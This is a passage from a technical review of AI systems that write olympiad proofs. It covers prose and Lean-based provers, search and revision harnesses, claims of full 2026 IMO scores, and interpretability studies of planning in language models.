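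Taking the most common of 16 grades mainly made the grades more consistent. But Ospanov and colleagues used a setting that keeps a model's answers similar across attempts, which limits how much voting can help. Their task is also harder in one respect than the one in Nemotron's search, because assigning partial marks requires finer distinctions than recognising a complete proof.

### More attempts or a different network

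Proof generation has a similar limit. On the development set, Moshkov and colleagues compared several ways to allocate the first round's compute. The RL checkpoint alone judged the proofs, and the jury then graded the top-ranked proof for each problem.

| First attempts per problem | Tokens | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury points out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 from RL | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
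| 256 from RL | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| 128 from RL, 64 from SFT | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| 128 from RL, 128 from SFT | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |

Doubling the number of attempts from the RL checkpoint added four points, while using about the same number of tokens for 64 attempts from the SFT checkpoint added 24. In the largest pool, the system accepted proofs from both checkpoints for six problems, from only the RL checkpoint for seven, and from only the SFT checkpoint for five. Doubling the RL attempts recovered only one of those five.

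More attempts help little if each one has almost no chance of success. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance, doubling from 128 attempts to 256 raises the overall chance only from 0.13% to 0.26%. A network with different training may have a much better chance on the same problem. AlphaProof's practice on variants of a problem also improves its chances on the original. But a different network does not always help. Adding 128 attempts from the base checkpoint did not lead to an accepted proof for any further problem.

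These results come from 30 problems and a jury of models, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The gap is still large at the same cost, which suggests that many failures are specific to a network and not just bad luck in sampling.

### What revision contributes

Revision matters a great deal when the system uses only one checkpoint. The RL checkpoint had accepted proofs for seven of the 30 development problems after the first round and for 23 after the eighth. The SFT checkpoint started better, with ten, but finished with 21. The three checkpoints together had 23 after two rounds and eventually 25, though they also used more computation.

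Moshkov and colleagues tried several more elaborate methods in earlier experiments, none of which improved the final result:

- **Sharing lessons between attempts.** The model summarised useful ideas and known mistakes from all the proofs of a problem. This sped up the early rounds, but after ten rounds it had accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 for the standard method.
- **Ranking proofs by how few zero scores they had.** This also helped early on and ended at the same 44.
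- **Combining four different proofs.** After one round, this produced accepted proofs for 22 of 47 problems, exactly as many as revising one proof at a time. The two methods agreed on 21 of them.
- **Quick triage.** Three judgments per proof, in place of up to 64, decided which 32 proofs to revise.

The result for combined proofs is a little surprising, since Google DeepMind credits Deep Think's success partly to combining lines of thought. Deep Think may combine them earlier or better, and one round of one implementation is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

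Triage also failed. Moshkov and colleagues took problems that the standard search had solved in a later round and traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. Triage would have discarded that draft in 44% of cases. Human experts confirmed that 13 of the 14 proofs it would have lost were fully correct, and the remaining problem had a faulty statement.

### Whole proofs instead of single steps

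AlphaProof's tree search adds one tactic at a time and estimates how many steps each position still needs, whereas Nemotron's search moves from one complete proof to another. A judge's score measures how sound a proof is now, which may be a poor predictor of how good its revisions will be. An elegant proof with a fatal flaw can look better than a clumsy one that lacks only a lemma. This could explain why triage failed, although three judgments are also noisier than 64. Nemotron compensates by keeping many candidates and trying out revisions, with little prediction of which ones will succeed.

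Critiques partly make up for this. A low value in AlphaProof's tree steers the search elsewhere, whereas a critique such as "the case n = 2 is missing" also shows what to write next. But if the whole approach is wrong, repairing individual gaps won't produce a valid proof. MiniMax therefore has its model revise each selected proof in two ways, by repairing the existing argument and by rewriting it with a different approach. The rewrites serve much the same purpose as the exploration term in AlphaZero's formula.

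The biggest difference from Lean is that the judges of written proofs can make mistakes. A longer search gives them more chances to accept a false proof, while in Lean it only takes more compute. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and the judges accept one in 1,000 of its wrong proofs. If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one wrong proof is 32% after 384 attempts and 82% after 1,728. Requiring more unanimous judgments lowers the rate for each proof, but not to zero if the judges all miss the same error. MiniMax's search stops early only when two candidates have passed, which helps if they don't contain the same mistake.

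Writing proofs in prose also has advantages. Nemotron worked from the problems in their ordinary wording, without the translation into Lean that AlphaProof needed, and could earn partial credit for unfinished proofs. It fully solved four problems, as many as AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 did in 2024, and one point each on Problems 3 and 6 raised its result from silver to gold.

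## Language models that write Lean proofs

A language model can also reason in prose and then write the proof in Lean, so formal proof and chain of thought don't exclude each other. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, combined them in a model that puts its reasoning into comments between the lines of Lean code. One of their examples asks for the sum of the roots of

(2x + 3)(x − 4) + (2x + 3)(x − 6) = 0.

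The model first writes a comment giving the roots as −3/2 and 5. It then factors the left side of the equation into (2x + 3)(2x − 10) and treats each factor as a case. It tries to finish the first case with `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, but Lean rejects this because the problem uses complex numbers, which have no order. The program cuts the proof off at the error, inserts the goals that Lean reports there, and lets the model continue. Another attempt passes with a tactic that needs no order. The plan was sound, so the program could keep everything before the error.

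Researchers disagree about how often a model should consult Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that provers consult it too often when they submit one tactic at a time and too rarely when they submit a whole proof. The lemma, a smaller result that is proved first and then used in the rest of the proof, is a useful unit in between. Two systems with reported formal solutions to five of the 2025 Olympiad problems organise their work around lemmas.

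### Seed-Prover's pool of lemmas

*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese company ByteDance. The model writes out its reasoning in prose, then several lemmas with their proofs, and finally a proof of the main theorem that uses them. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed attempt often yields some proved lemmas. A program stores these in a pool for use in other attempts.

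Training rewards the model for proofs that Lean accepts and penalises it for starting on the theorem before stating any lemmas. The training prompts include a random selection of hints, failed attempts and error messages, so the model gets practice in using them. At test time it has three settings:

- In the light setting, the model revises each attempt up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. This takes an hour or two.
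- In the medium setting, it also runs a separate round of revisions on each difficult lemma that it stated but couldn't prove. The finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.
- In the heavy setting, it first generates about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, such as that a function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days the pool holds several thousand facts. The program picks a few hundred of them for a final attempt in the medium setting.

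Revision greatly reduces the sampling needed. The light setting, which uses about as much compute as writing 64 to 256 whole proofs, solved Problem 2 from 2022. Without revision, solving that problem required sampling up to 8,192 proofs.

The heavy setting is more like AlphaGeometry's deduction engine than a plan, because it collects facts before anyone knows which ones the proof will need. ByteDance chose this approach because a broad search for facts may help with problems the model can't solve, whereas a method that starts from a full prose proof can only formalize what the model can already more or less solve.

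ByteDance took part in the 2025 Olympiad by invitation with Seed-Prover, and its proofs were due by 18 July. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, and another language model proposed answers where a problem asked for one. By the deadline the company had complete proofs of Problems 2, 3, 4 and 5, worth 28 points, which was the silver cutoff. Seed-Prover finished Problem 1 only after the deadline, so the five solved problems reported in the paper's abstract, which would have been enough for gold, are not its contest result. Seed-Prover also proved 121 of 155 past Olympiad problems, including 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

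A separate program, Seed-Geometry, solved Problem 2 in two seconds once it had the formal version. It works like AlphaGeometry, except that its language model is not given the statement to be proved. ByteDance also trained a value network to estimate how many steps remained, but dropped it because its errors could make an extensive search worse. The program still solved 43 of the 50 past geometry problems, one more than AlphaGeometry 2. A fast engine can apparently make up for suggestions generated without the goal, at least in geometry.

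### Aristotle's plans and searches

*Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, gives prose a more direct role. A language model prepares the work in four steps:

1. It writes a proof in prose.
2. It breaks the proof into a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof of its own.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. It corrects any statements in which Lean finds errors.

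A search program then tries to prove the lemmas and the main theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones and adds others. Its instructions give two possible causes of failure, an unworkable strategy or steps too large for the search.

Aristotle's search resembles AlphaProof's, but its network also writes a hidden chain of thought before each step and leaves comments that it can read later in the proof. The program can also try to disprove each individual goal, which lets it abandon false lemmas.

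Harmonic had to enforce the comments early in training, but later the reward alone was enough to keep them. The company takes this as confirmation that the comments help the search. That is plausible, but a better test would be to remove the comments and count how many proofs the system still finds.

Harmonic's Aristotle produced verified solutions to Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 Olympiad and failed on Problem 6. People translated the problem statements into Lean, and the system translated all the lemmas. The run used a network with more than 200 billion parameters, many plans in parallel and further training on the system's own search attempts. For geometry, Harmonic built a faster AlphaGeometry-style engine that works outside Lean.

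It is unclear how much of this success is due to the plans. Harmonic writes that the lemmas "meaningfully improve performance" over the search alone, but gives no figures. The nearest substitute is Seed-Prover's results on 657 Putnam problems. It solved 201 in its light setting, and a total of 331 after retrying the failures in its medium setting, which does extra work on individual lemmas. However, the medium setting also uses more computation. A proper ablation would run the same search with the same computing budget, with and without a lemma list.

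The published proofs show that the system introduces useful ideas of its own. For Problem 3, it defined the set of primes p with f(p) > 1, which Google DeepMind's prose proof calls "active" primes. For Problem 1, it reasoned about permutations instead of using the usual geometric argument about lines crossing a triangle. That argument is obvious on paper but cumbersome in Lean, so the formal language affects which plans are practical.

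### Problem 4 in three stages

Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how work is divided among prose, search and Lean. It concerns an infinite sequence of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term (a proper divisor is any positive divisor except the number itself). Contestants had to find every possible first term. The number 78 works because 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so every term is 78. Starting from 100 fails because the next terms are 50 + 25 + 20 = 95 and 19 + 5 + 1 = 25, and 25 has only two proper divisors.

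An important step is to show that every term is divisible by 6. Harmonic published part of a prose draft in which Aristotle observed that the next term is smaller in a certain case and concluded that the sequence would keep decreasing. One decrease doesn't imply another, and the system corrected this error while formalizing the proof. The following reconstruction illustrates how such a repair can happen, but is not Aristotle's actual code.

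First, the prose plan provides intermediate goals. With the facts about the sequence `a` already in place, a first plan might look like this, where `sorry` marks a missing proof:

```
lemma falls (n : ℕ) (h : ¬ 6 ∣ a n) :
    a (n + 1) < a n := by sorry

theorem all_divisible (n : ℕ) :
    6 ∣ a n := by sorry
```

Second, the search tries to fill the gaps. The lemma `falls` has two cases, and in both the three largest proper divisors of a term N add up to less than N. If N is odd, they are at most N/3, N/5 and N/7, which add up to 71N/105. If N is even but not divisible by 3, they are at most N/2, N/4 and N/5, which add up to 19N/20.

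Third, Lean prevents the plan from skipping a step. To prove the theorem, the search assumes that some term is not divisible by 6 and applies `falls`. It can apply the lemma again only if the next term isn't divisible by 6 either, and nothing in the plan says so. In prose, the words "it becomes strictly decreasing" conceal this gap. In Lean it remains an open goal, and the proof is not accepted until something closes it. A revised plan can add the missing lemma:

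```
lemma stays (n : ℕ) (h : ¬ 6 ∣ a n) :
    ¬ 6 ∣ a (n + 1) := by sorry
```

This is true. An odd term has only odd divisors, and the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so the next term is also odd. Even terms need a few more cases. Together, the two lemmas imply that a term not divisible by 6 would start an infinite decreasing sequence of positive integers, which is impossible.

The lemma list amounts to a prediction that the lemmas can be proved and that the theorem will follow from them. Lean and the search test this prediction, and the result changes the next list. This brings Aristotle closer to planning than a loop that only repairs finished proofs. Still, it mostly finds good plans by trying many, and Harmonic describes no step that compares whole plans before the search starts.

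### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. A translation may drop a condition, or add one that makes the problem trivial. Even a formula copied symbol by symbol can change meaning, because in Lean's natural numbers 1 / 2 and 2 − 3 both equal 0.

Mistranslating a lemma into Lean does little harm, because a false or useless lemma can't make Lean accept an invalid proof of the theorem. An error in the main statement is much worse, so ByteDance and Harmonic both had people translate the contest problems.

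Automatic translation is still unreliable. *Euclean* (2026) reports a test of Aristotle on 100 machine-translated geometry problems. Aristotle proved 25, 19 remained open, and the other 56 were apparently false or trivially misstated.

### Magenta's checks on translation and argument

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation and adds language models that look for mismatches. The system connects existing models in a loop and needs no training of its own. One example is a 2026 AIME problem on counting the functions π from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself that return every element to its place after six applications.

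1. The reasoner, a model that works in prose, misread six applications as seven. Since 7 is prime and no cycle on six elements has length 7, it concluded that only the function that moves nothing qualifies, and answered 1.
2. The formaliser, which sees the problem and the answer but not the reasoning, wrote a Lean statement with six applications and the answer 1.
3. The statement judge accepted it. This judge checks only whether the statement matches the problem and the proposed answer, and its instructions forbid it to correct the answer.
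4. The prover followed the reasoning and wrote a proof for seven applications. The checker rejects any proof whose theorem differs from the accepted statement, and the accepted statement was false anyway.
5. The error judge, which decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault, blamed the mathematics and sent the problem back to the reasoner.
6. The reasoner now counted the permutations whose cycles all have length 1, 2, 3 or 6 and found 396. The prover produced a proof that Lean accepted.

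If the error judge had blamed the code, the prover would have tried again with the same statement and reasoning.

The statement judge made a large difference in an ablation on the 30 AIME problems. With the judge, the system returned 19 verified answers, all correct. Without it, the system returned 11, and five were wrong although Lean had accepted the proofs. In three of the five, the Lean statement was a weakened version of the problem, in one it omitted an essential part, and in one it mistranslated the geometry. In a larger sample of translations, about two-thirds were valid Lean, but the judge rejected two-thirds of those as unfaithful. Because the judge is itself a language model, Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft" certificate.

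The AIME example has another weakness. The accepted Lean proof ends with `decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by direct computation, here over all 720 permutations, instead of counting cycles. Lean therefore confirmed the answer without checking the prose argument. This doesn't matter in a contest scored only on answers, but it would in an Olympiad, where graders mark the argument.

For the 2026 Olympiad, Leang and colleagues therefore added a final judge that compares the original problem and the complete prose solution with the Lean statement and proof. If the prose contains a substantive step that the formal proof omits, or the two don't support the same conclusion, the judge marks the solution incomplete. A solution counts only if it passes both Lean and this judge.

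By that standard, the system solved all six problems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a former IMO medallist also marked the solutions independently of each other, but their marks are not official. Leang and colleagues write that Codex used the official marking scheme, but that scheme is confidential, so it is unclear which document they mean.

They also describe their reasoner, K2-Horizon-7B, as the smallest reported to solve all six problems. It has seven billion parameters, but the whole system is much larger because it also includes a prover with 119 billion and a final judge with 375 billion.

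The solution to Problem 2, a geometry problem, suggests why the combination works. It puts the triangle into coordinates and turns the three given angle conditions into equations. It multiplies each equation by a polynomial, such as 2(x + y)(1 − q), and adds the results to get the relation it needs. Choosing the polynomials takes ingenuity or a lot of trial and error, but Lean can check the sum mechanically by expanding it.

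The reasoner needed an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction per problem. When the researchers discarded the feedback and drew 8 to 16 independent attempts, only one of the six problems passed. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of feedback, because the main system could make up to 4,096 proof attempts for a single statement. But if the statement contains a wrong answer, as in the AIME example, no proof of it exists, so more attempts can't help and the system has to return to the mathematics and change the answer.

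## The 2026 Olympiad: full scores with and without a harness

Magenta solved all six problems of the 2026 contest using a loop in which several models sent faulty arguments back for correction. Other groups reported full scores, some with elaborate harnesses and one with a single language model and no tools. The evidence for these scores also varies widely.

### Private tests and the best of several attempts

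The weakest evidence comes from tests that outsiders ran. In one, by Deedy Das, AI agents did the marking. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the four systems with full marks in his test came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with its model Kimi K3. The article doesn't give the number of attempts.

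The number of attempts can greatly change a total score. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, describes its own test in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026). It gave each model one tool, for submitting a solution, and checked the run records for web browsing. But it ran several attempts per model and kept the best score on each problem. Suppose a model has an even chance of a complete proof on every problem and otherwise scores zero. It will average 21 points in a single run, which is a bronze medal in 2026. With four attempts at each problem and only the best counted, it solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and averages 39 points. The model's ability is the same in both cases, and choosing the best attempt requires marks that no contestant has.

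### The announcements by Xiaohongshu and Huawei

Two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Huawei, were the first to announce full scores, for systems called dots-note-3.0 and Celia. According to The Straits Times, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that its rules prohibited human intervention and that its solutions went to the organisers for grading.

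If so, these scores come from the best graders available. However, neither The Straits Times nor *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) cites a statement from the organisers about them. A year earlier, the IMO's president had vouched for Google DeepMind's 35 points, although Dawn (2025) took his words from the company's announcement. No similar confirmation of the two perfect scores seems to be public. The claims are still plausible, since the official graders did mark machine proofs in 2026, including those that earned Nemotron its 30 points.

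Huawei attributes "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" to Celia but has apparently not published a method. Dots studio, Xiaohongshu's AI lab, has said a little more about its system. According to the lab's account, relayed in Van Weelie (2026), *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, it built a harness around a branch of its model. The system generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The perfect score therefore belongs to that branch running in the harness, not to the model the lab released in August. The page for the released model, dots studio's *dots 3 note prev*, doesn't mention the Olympiad and lists a full report as "coming soon".

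TEMPO, a training method from the lab that is relevant to planning, divides a long task into stretches of several interactions each. After each stretch, the model stops acting and reasons about how much reward it can still expect, and training uses this estimate before the task is over. Like AlphaProof, the model estimates value, but it does so by reasoning in text. If the Olympiad system used such estimates to drop unpromising proofs partway through, it would be choosing by predicted outcome. The lab doesn't say in its account whether it did. There is also little evidence that TEMPO works. Van Weelie found only a chart caption, which gives a score 31.5% above the baseline on a set of interactive puzzles but not the number of runs.

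### Claude Opus 5 without a harness

The best-documented full score is that of Claude Opus 5, a language model that Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, two months before the contest, so it can't have learned the solutions in training. The test went as follows:

1. The model received each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It had no tools and no harness.
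2. It could write up to 256,000 tokens per attempt, at the highest setting for thinking effort. If an attempt used up the limit, Anthropic sampled a new one at lower effort. One solution required this.
3. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, 24 in total.
4. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, judged every solution separately. They used marking schemes that a model had written and that Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A solution counted as correct only if all three judges agreed, and all 24 passed.
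5. Human experts marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance. They gave each of the six full marks, for a total of 42.

The repeated attempts give evidence of how often a single attempt succeeds, which the 2025 results left open. If Opus 5's average chance of success were below 88%, it would get 24 out of 24 less than one time in 20. By the same reasoning, the six proofs that people marked support a lower bound of only about 60%.

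The resampling weakens this slightly, because a strict count would include at least one failure to finish for Opus 5, as it would for a student who ran out of time. But the rule for discarding attempts depended only on length, so nobody was selecting correct proofs.

The marking is a bigger concern. Two of the three judges are Claude models, and judges from different companies can also share errors, as they did on two of Nemotron's proofs. Human experts checked only a quarter of the 24 solutions. If three solutions were wrong, each on a different problem, there would be a (3/4)³, or 42%, chance that the experts' sample included none of them. Anthropic also doesn't name the experts, and writes that they followed "the IMO rubric", although the official marking schemes are confidential. Still, six complete proofs from six attempts chosen in advance is a strong result, even if a few of the other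 18 solutions have flaws.

Opus 5's six attempts, at 256,000 tokens each, come to at most about 1.5 million tokens, not counting discarded ones, whereas Nemotron's search had used 707 million by the time it had found all six of its submitted proofs. The difference in computation may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Opus 5. But Nemotron's search evidently needed many of its proofs and judgments because its network rarely succeeded on the harder problems.

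### What success without a harness tests

If separate attempts succeed without tools or selection, the model doesn't need a search program around it to solve those problems. No program kept a list of alternatives for Opus 5, scored its unfinished proofs or identified for it where an argument had failed. AlphaProof needed such a program for every proof it found in 2024.

The model may still have searched for these proofs. A limit of 256,000 tokens leaves room for several hundred pages of working, in which a model could try and abandon a dozen approaches before writing the final proof. It could also look ahead in its activations. Anthropic reports no analysis of the model's working. Repeating the test with lower token limits would show when the proofs begin to fail. If the model could still produce them with hardly any working, search in text could not explain them. Failure would be harder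 to interpret, because the model might have needed the space for search or just for long calculations.

A search program may also have contributed before the contest, through the model's training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models and doesn't say whether any of it came from systems that search for proofs. If it did, the network could have learned from the results of those searches, like the program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored table. The test shows what the model needs while it solves a problem, but doesn't show what was needed to train it.

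### The same models in two harnesses

A weaker model may need help that Opus 5 doesn't need. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) gave the 2026 problems to five models, first in the coding agent from each model's provider and then in their own harness, AutoFyn.

In each round of AutoFyn, a coordinating agent assigns other agents to explore approaches, write competing plans, turn them into proofs and review the results. AutoFyn can send a plan back before any agent writes a proof from it, unlike the loops that only revise finished proofs. The next round starts with an empty context and uses only the notes saved from earlier rounds, including which approaches failed. Hasan and colleagues compare this to expert iteration, in which a search finds better steps than the network would choose alone and the network then trains on them, although AutoFyn updates only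 the notes and leaves the network unchanged.

AutoFyn's outside check for mathematics can refute a claim but can't confirm it. The system tests calculations with algebra software, and when a proof claims a bound, it searches small and degenerate cases for counterexamples. Such a search could have exposed the popular wrong answer to Problem 6 in 2025, because the diagonal arrangement is not optimal even on a 4 × 4 grid.

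The table gives the average scores out of 42.

| Model | Provider's coding agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | +2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | +6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | +6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | +11.3 |

Claude Fable 5 could not improve because it already had full marks. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is small and apparently based on one run in each harness, so it could be chance. The three weaker models had three runs in each harness, and all gained more. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went from the bronze range to the gold range and overtook the score Claude Opus 4.8 got in its own provider's agent.

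None of the 18 runs of the weaker models solved Problem 3. Without that problem the maximum is 35 points, and AutoFyn brought Opus 4.8 close to it, with only about one point lost on the other five problems over three runs. Stronger models did solve Problem 3, Fable 5 in both harnesses and Opus 5 without one. The weaker models might also have solved it in AutoFyn with more runs. Only nine of their 18 runs used AutoFyn, and nine failures in a row would occur about one time in 20 even if each run had a 28% chance of success.

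### How the grading affects the gains

Hasan and colleagues gave a proof seven points only if it was complete, and none if it lacked an essential step. Totals such as 40 are not multiples of seven, so some proofs must have scored between zero and seven, presumably because of minor flaws. A different leading model audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. All of this happened after the runs ended, so the marks could not guide the search. But the medallists started from a model's verdict instead of marking the proofs afresh, so they may have been more likely to miss errors that the model had missed.

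The contest gives more credit for unfinished work. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) for the United States shows that two of the six team members solved Problem 3 completely, three earned four points and one earned a single point. One team member took silver with 26 points, five of which came from partial solutions to Problems 3 and 6. Without those five points, the student would have won bronze with 21. Inferring medals from the AutoFyn scores is therefore risky.

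The strict standard also magnifies some improvements. If a proof lacks only one necessary lemma, a harness that supplies it raises the score from zero to seven, whereas an official marker might have given the first version four or five points. The totals don't show whether GLM 5.2's gain came from new ideas or from finishing proofs that were almost complete.

The results also don't show which part of AutoFyn helped. The harnesses differed in running time, tools, number of agents and access to outside information, which matters because solutions were public within days of the contest. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their totals "compare deployments rather than the loop alone". A fairer test would give both harnesses the same tools and number of tokens, then switch off the plans, the reviews and the saved notes one at a time.

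A second comparison, in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The paper describes a workflow that spreads solving, reviewing, note-keeping and verification over several sessions. Running only in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, open models scored below GPT-5.6 in most of the four 2026 science Olympiads tested. With the workflow, the open model Kimi K3 earned full marks in mathematics, physics and informatics.

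The same work suggests that, without a harness, formal proofs are harder to produce than prose ones. On 50 Putnam problems in Lean, four models that answered directly, without tools, each solved between zero and three. The full workflow solved all 672 problems in the collection. A prose proof can leave routine details to the reader, but a single misnamed theorem makes a Lean proof fail, and a model without tools can't check for such errors before it submits.

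## Evidence of planning inside the language model

Claude Opus 5 wrote its 2026 proofs without a program around it, so any planning during the test happened in its chain of thought or its activations. Researchers have looked for planning in both, mostly in much smaller models and on tasks far simpler than an Olympiad proof.

### Four behaviours in a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used the game Countdown to study search carried out in text. The player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

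They trained two models of three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and to solve more games, and it finished at about 60%, compared with 30% for Llama. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that four behaviours explained the gap, and had another language model count them in the outputs:

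- verification, or checking a result against what the problem asks for
- backtracking, or giving up an approach after finding that it fails
- subgoal setting, or picking an intermediate result to aim for
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the numbers that could produce it

Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before the training. To find out whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and trained the models on 1,000 of these before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when every example solution ended in a wrong answer. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so the extra length alone didn't help. Further training on ordinary mathematical text rich in the four behaviours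 also let Llama match Qwen, but training on similar text without them did not.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that a model already does in some of its successful attempts, which would explain why Llama needed the examples. When the examples contained all four behaviours, the training increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. The two that declined are the closest to planning, because in both the model chooses a step by what it should lead to. Trial and error may be good enough in Countdown, where four numbers allow 4! × 5 × 4³ = 7,680 combinations of order, brackets and operations, many of them equivalent, and each takes one line to check. A hard proof has far more possible steps, and a model may write pages before finding out that one of them was a mistake.

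### An approach proposed, tested and abandoned

An invented trace for the same four numbers shows what such a search looks like:

1. "32 is 30 + 2, so I need to make 2 from 25, 3 and 4."
2. "25 − 3 × 4 is 13. (25 + 3) ÷ 4 is 7. Nothing gives 2."
3. "So 30 + 2 won't work."
4. "32 is also 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3."
5. "30 − 25 is 5, and 5 + 3 is 8."
6. "Check: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32."

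Lines 1 and 4 give what each approach would require, line 2 checks the first approach, and line 3 drops it. As written, the trace passes all four tests for planning: it contains two alternatives, the consequences of each, a comparison with the target and a change of course. The last test still needs an experiment, because the model might have gone on to 8 × 4 regardless of what was in line 2. A researcher could edit line 2 so that it appears to contain a way to make 2, then let the model continue. If the model still abandons 30 + 2, the check in line 2 did not influence the choice.

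*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes similar experiments on longer reasoning. They look for sentences with an unusually large effect on the final answer or on later sentences. One method prevents the model from attending to a chosen sentence. The paper reports that its three methods largely agree on the structure they find. However, such experiments can miss an important sentence when the model repeats itself. If a model tests n = 2 in one place and repeats the result in another, removing either sentence may change nothing, even though the proof needs one of them. The paper also does not formally examine how models correct their errors, which is the part of a trace most relevant to backtracking.

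### The rhyme experiment

To test whether a chess network looks ahead, researchers could alter how its activations represent its move after next, then check whether it still picks the next move that prepares for the original one. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, they could alter the representation of where a box will end up and see whether the next push changes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) credits Jenner and colleagues (2024) with evidence of learned lookahead in a chess network.

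Rhyming verse allows a similar test of a language model, because the last word of a line has to meet a condition known before the line begins. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's computations with millions of features, each of which tends to activate for one concept, such as a particular word.

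The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet that opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its usual second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it.

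The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they added a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, making the same change anywhere else in the prompt had no effect.

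The experiment is strong evidence of lookahead over about half a dozen words. The network represented two candidate endings, and changing them changed the line from early on. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The experiment also doesn't show that the network predicted how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out and compared it with one ending in "habit". "Grab it" may just activate both words, and the more strongly activated one may then shape the line.

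### Replications in open models

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model or the transcoder. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models with one to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for "pain" lines − average activation for "sick" lines)

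and added it to the activations at a single position near the end of the first line. After a first line that ended in "brick", one model would normally write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the vector added, it preferred "sun and rain" to "every trick".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The model produced the new rhyme from steered lines about as often as it produced the original rhyme from unsteered lines, so steering had evidently also changed the words before the rhyme. They conclude that even models with one billion parameters plan in this way.

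Steering at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's result. If a researcher makes the representation of "brick" resemble that of "pain", the model behaves roughly as if the first line had ended in "pain" and writes a different second line, which it could do without choosing a final word in advance. At the line break, where Anthropic found its effect, steering worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

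Ma and Rui show that finding a plan inside a model can be misleading without a test of whether the model uses it. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict the coming rhyme from the line break. The probes worked in large models from three families. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the other rhyme, with a wide margin of error (48–78%) because the test used only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. These two models had the information at the line break but used the earlier rhyme word itself when producing the rhyme.

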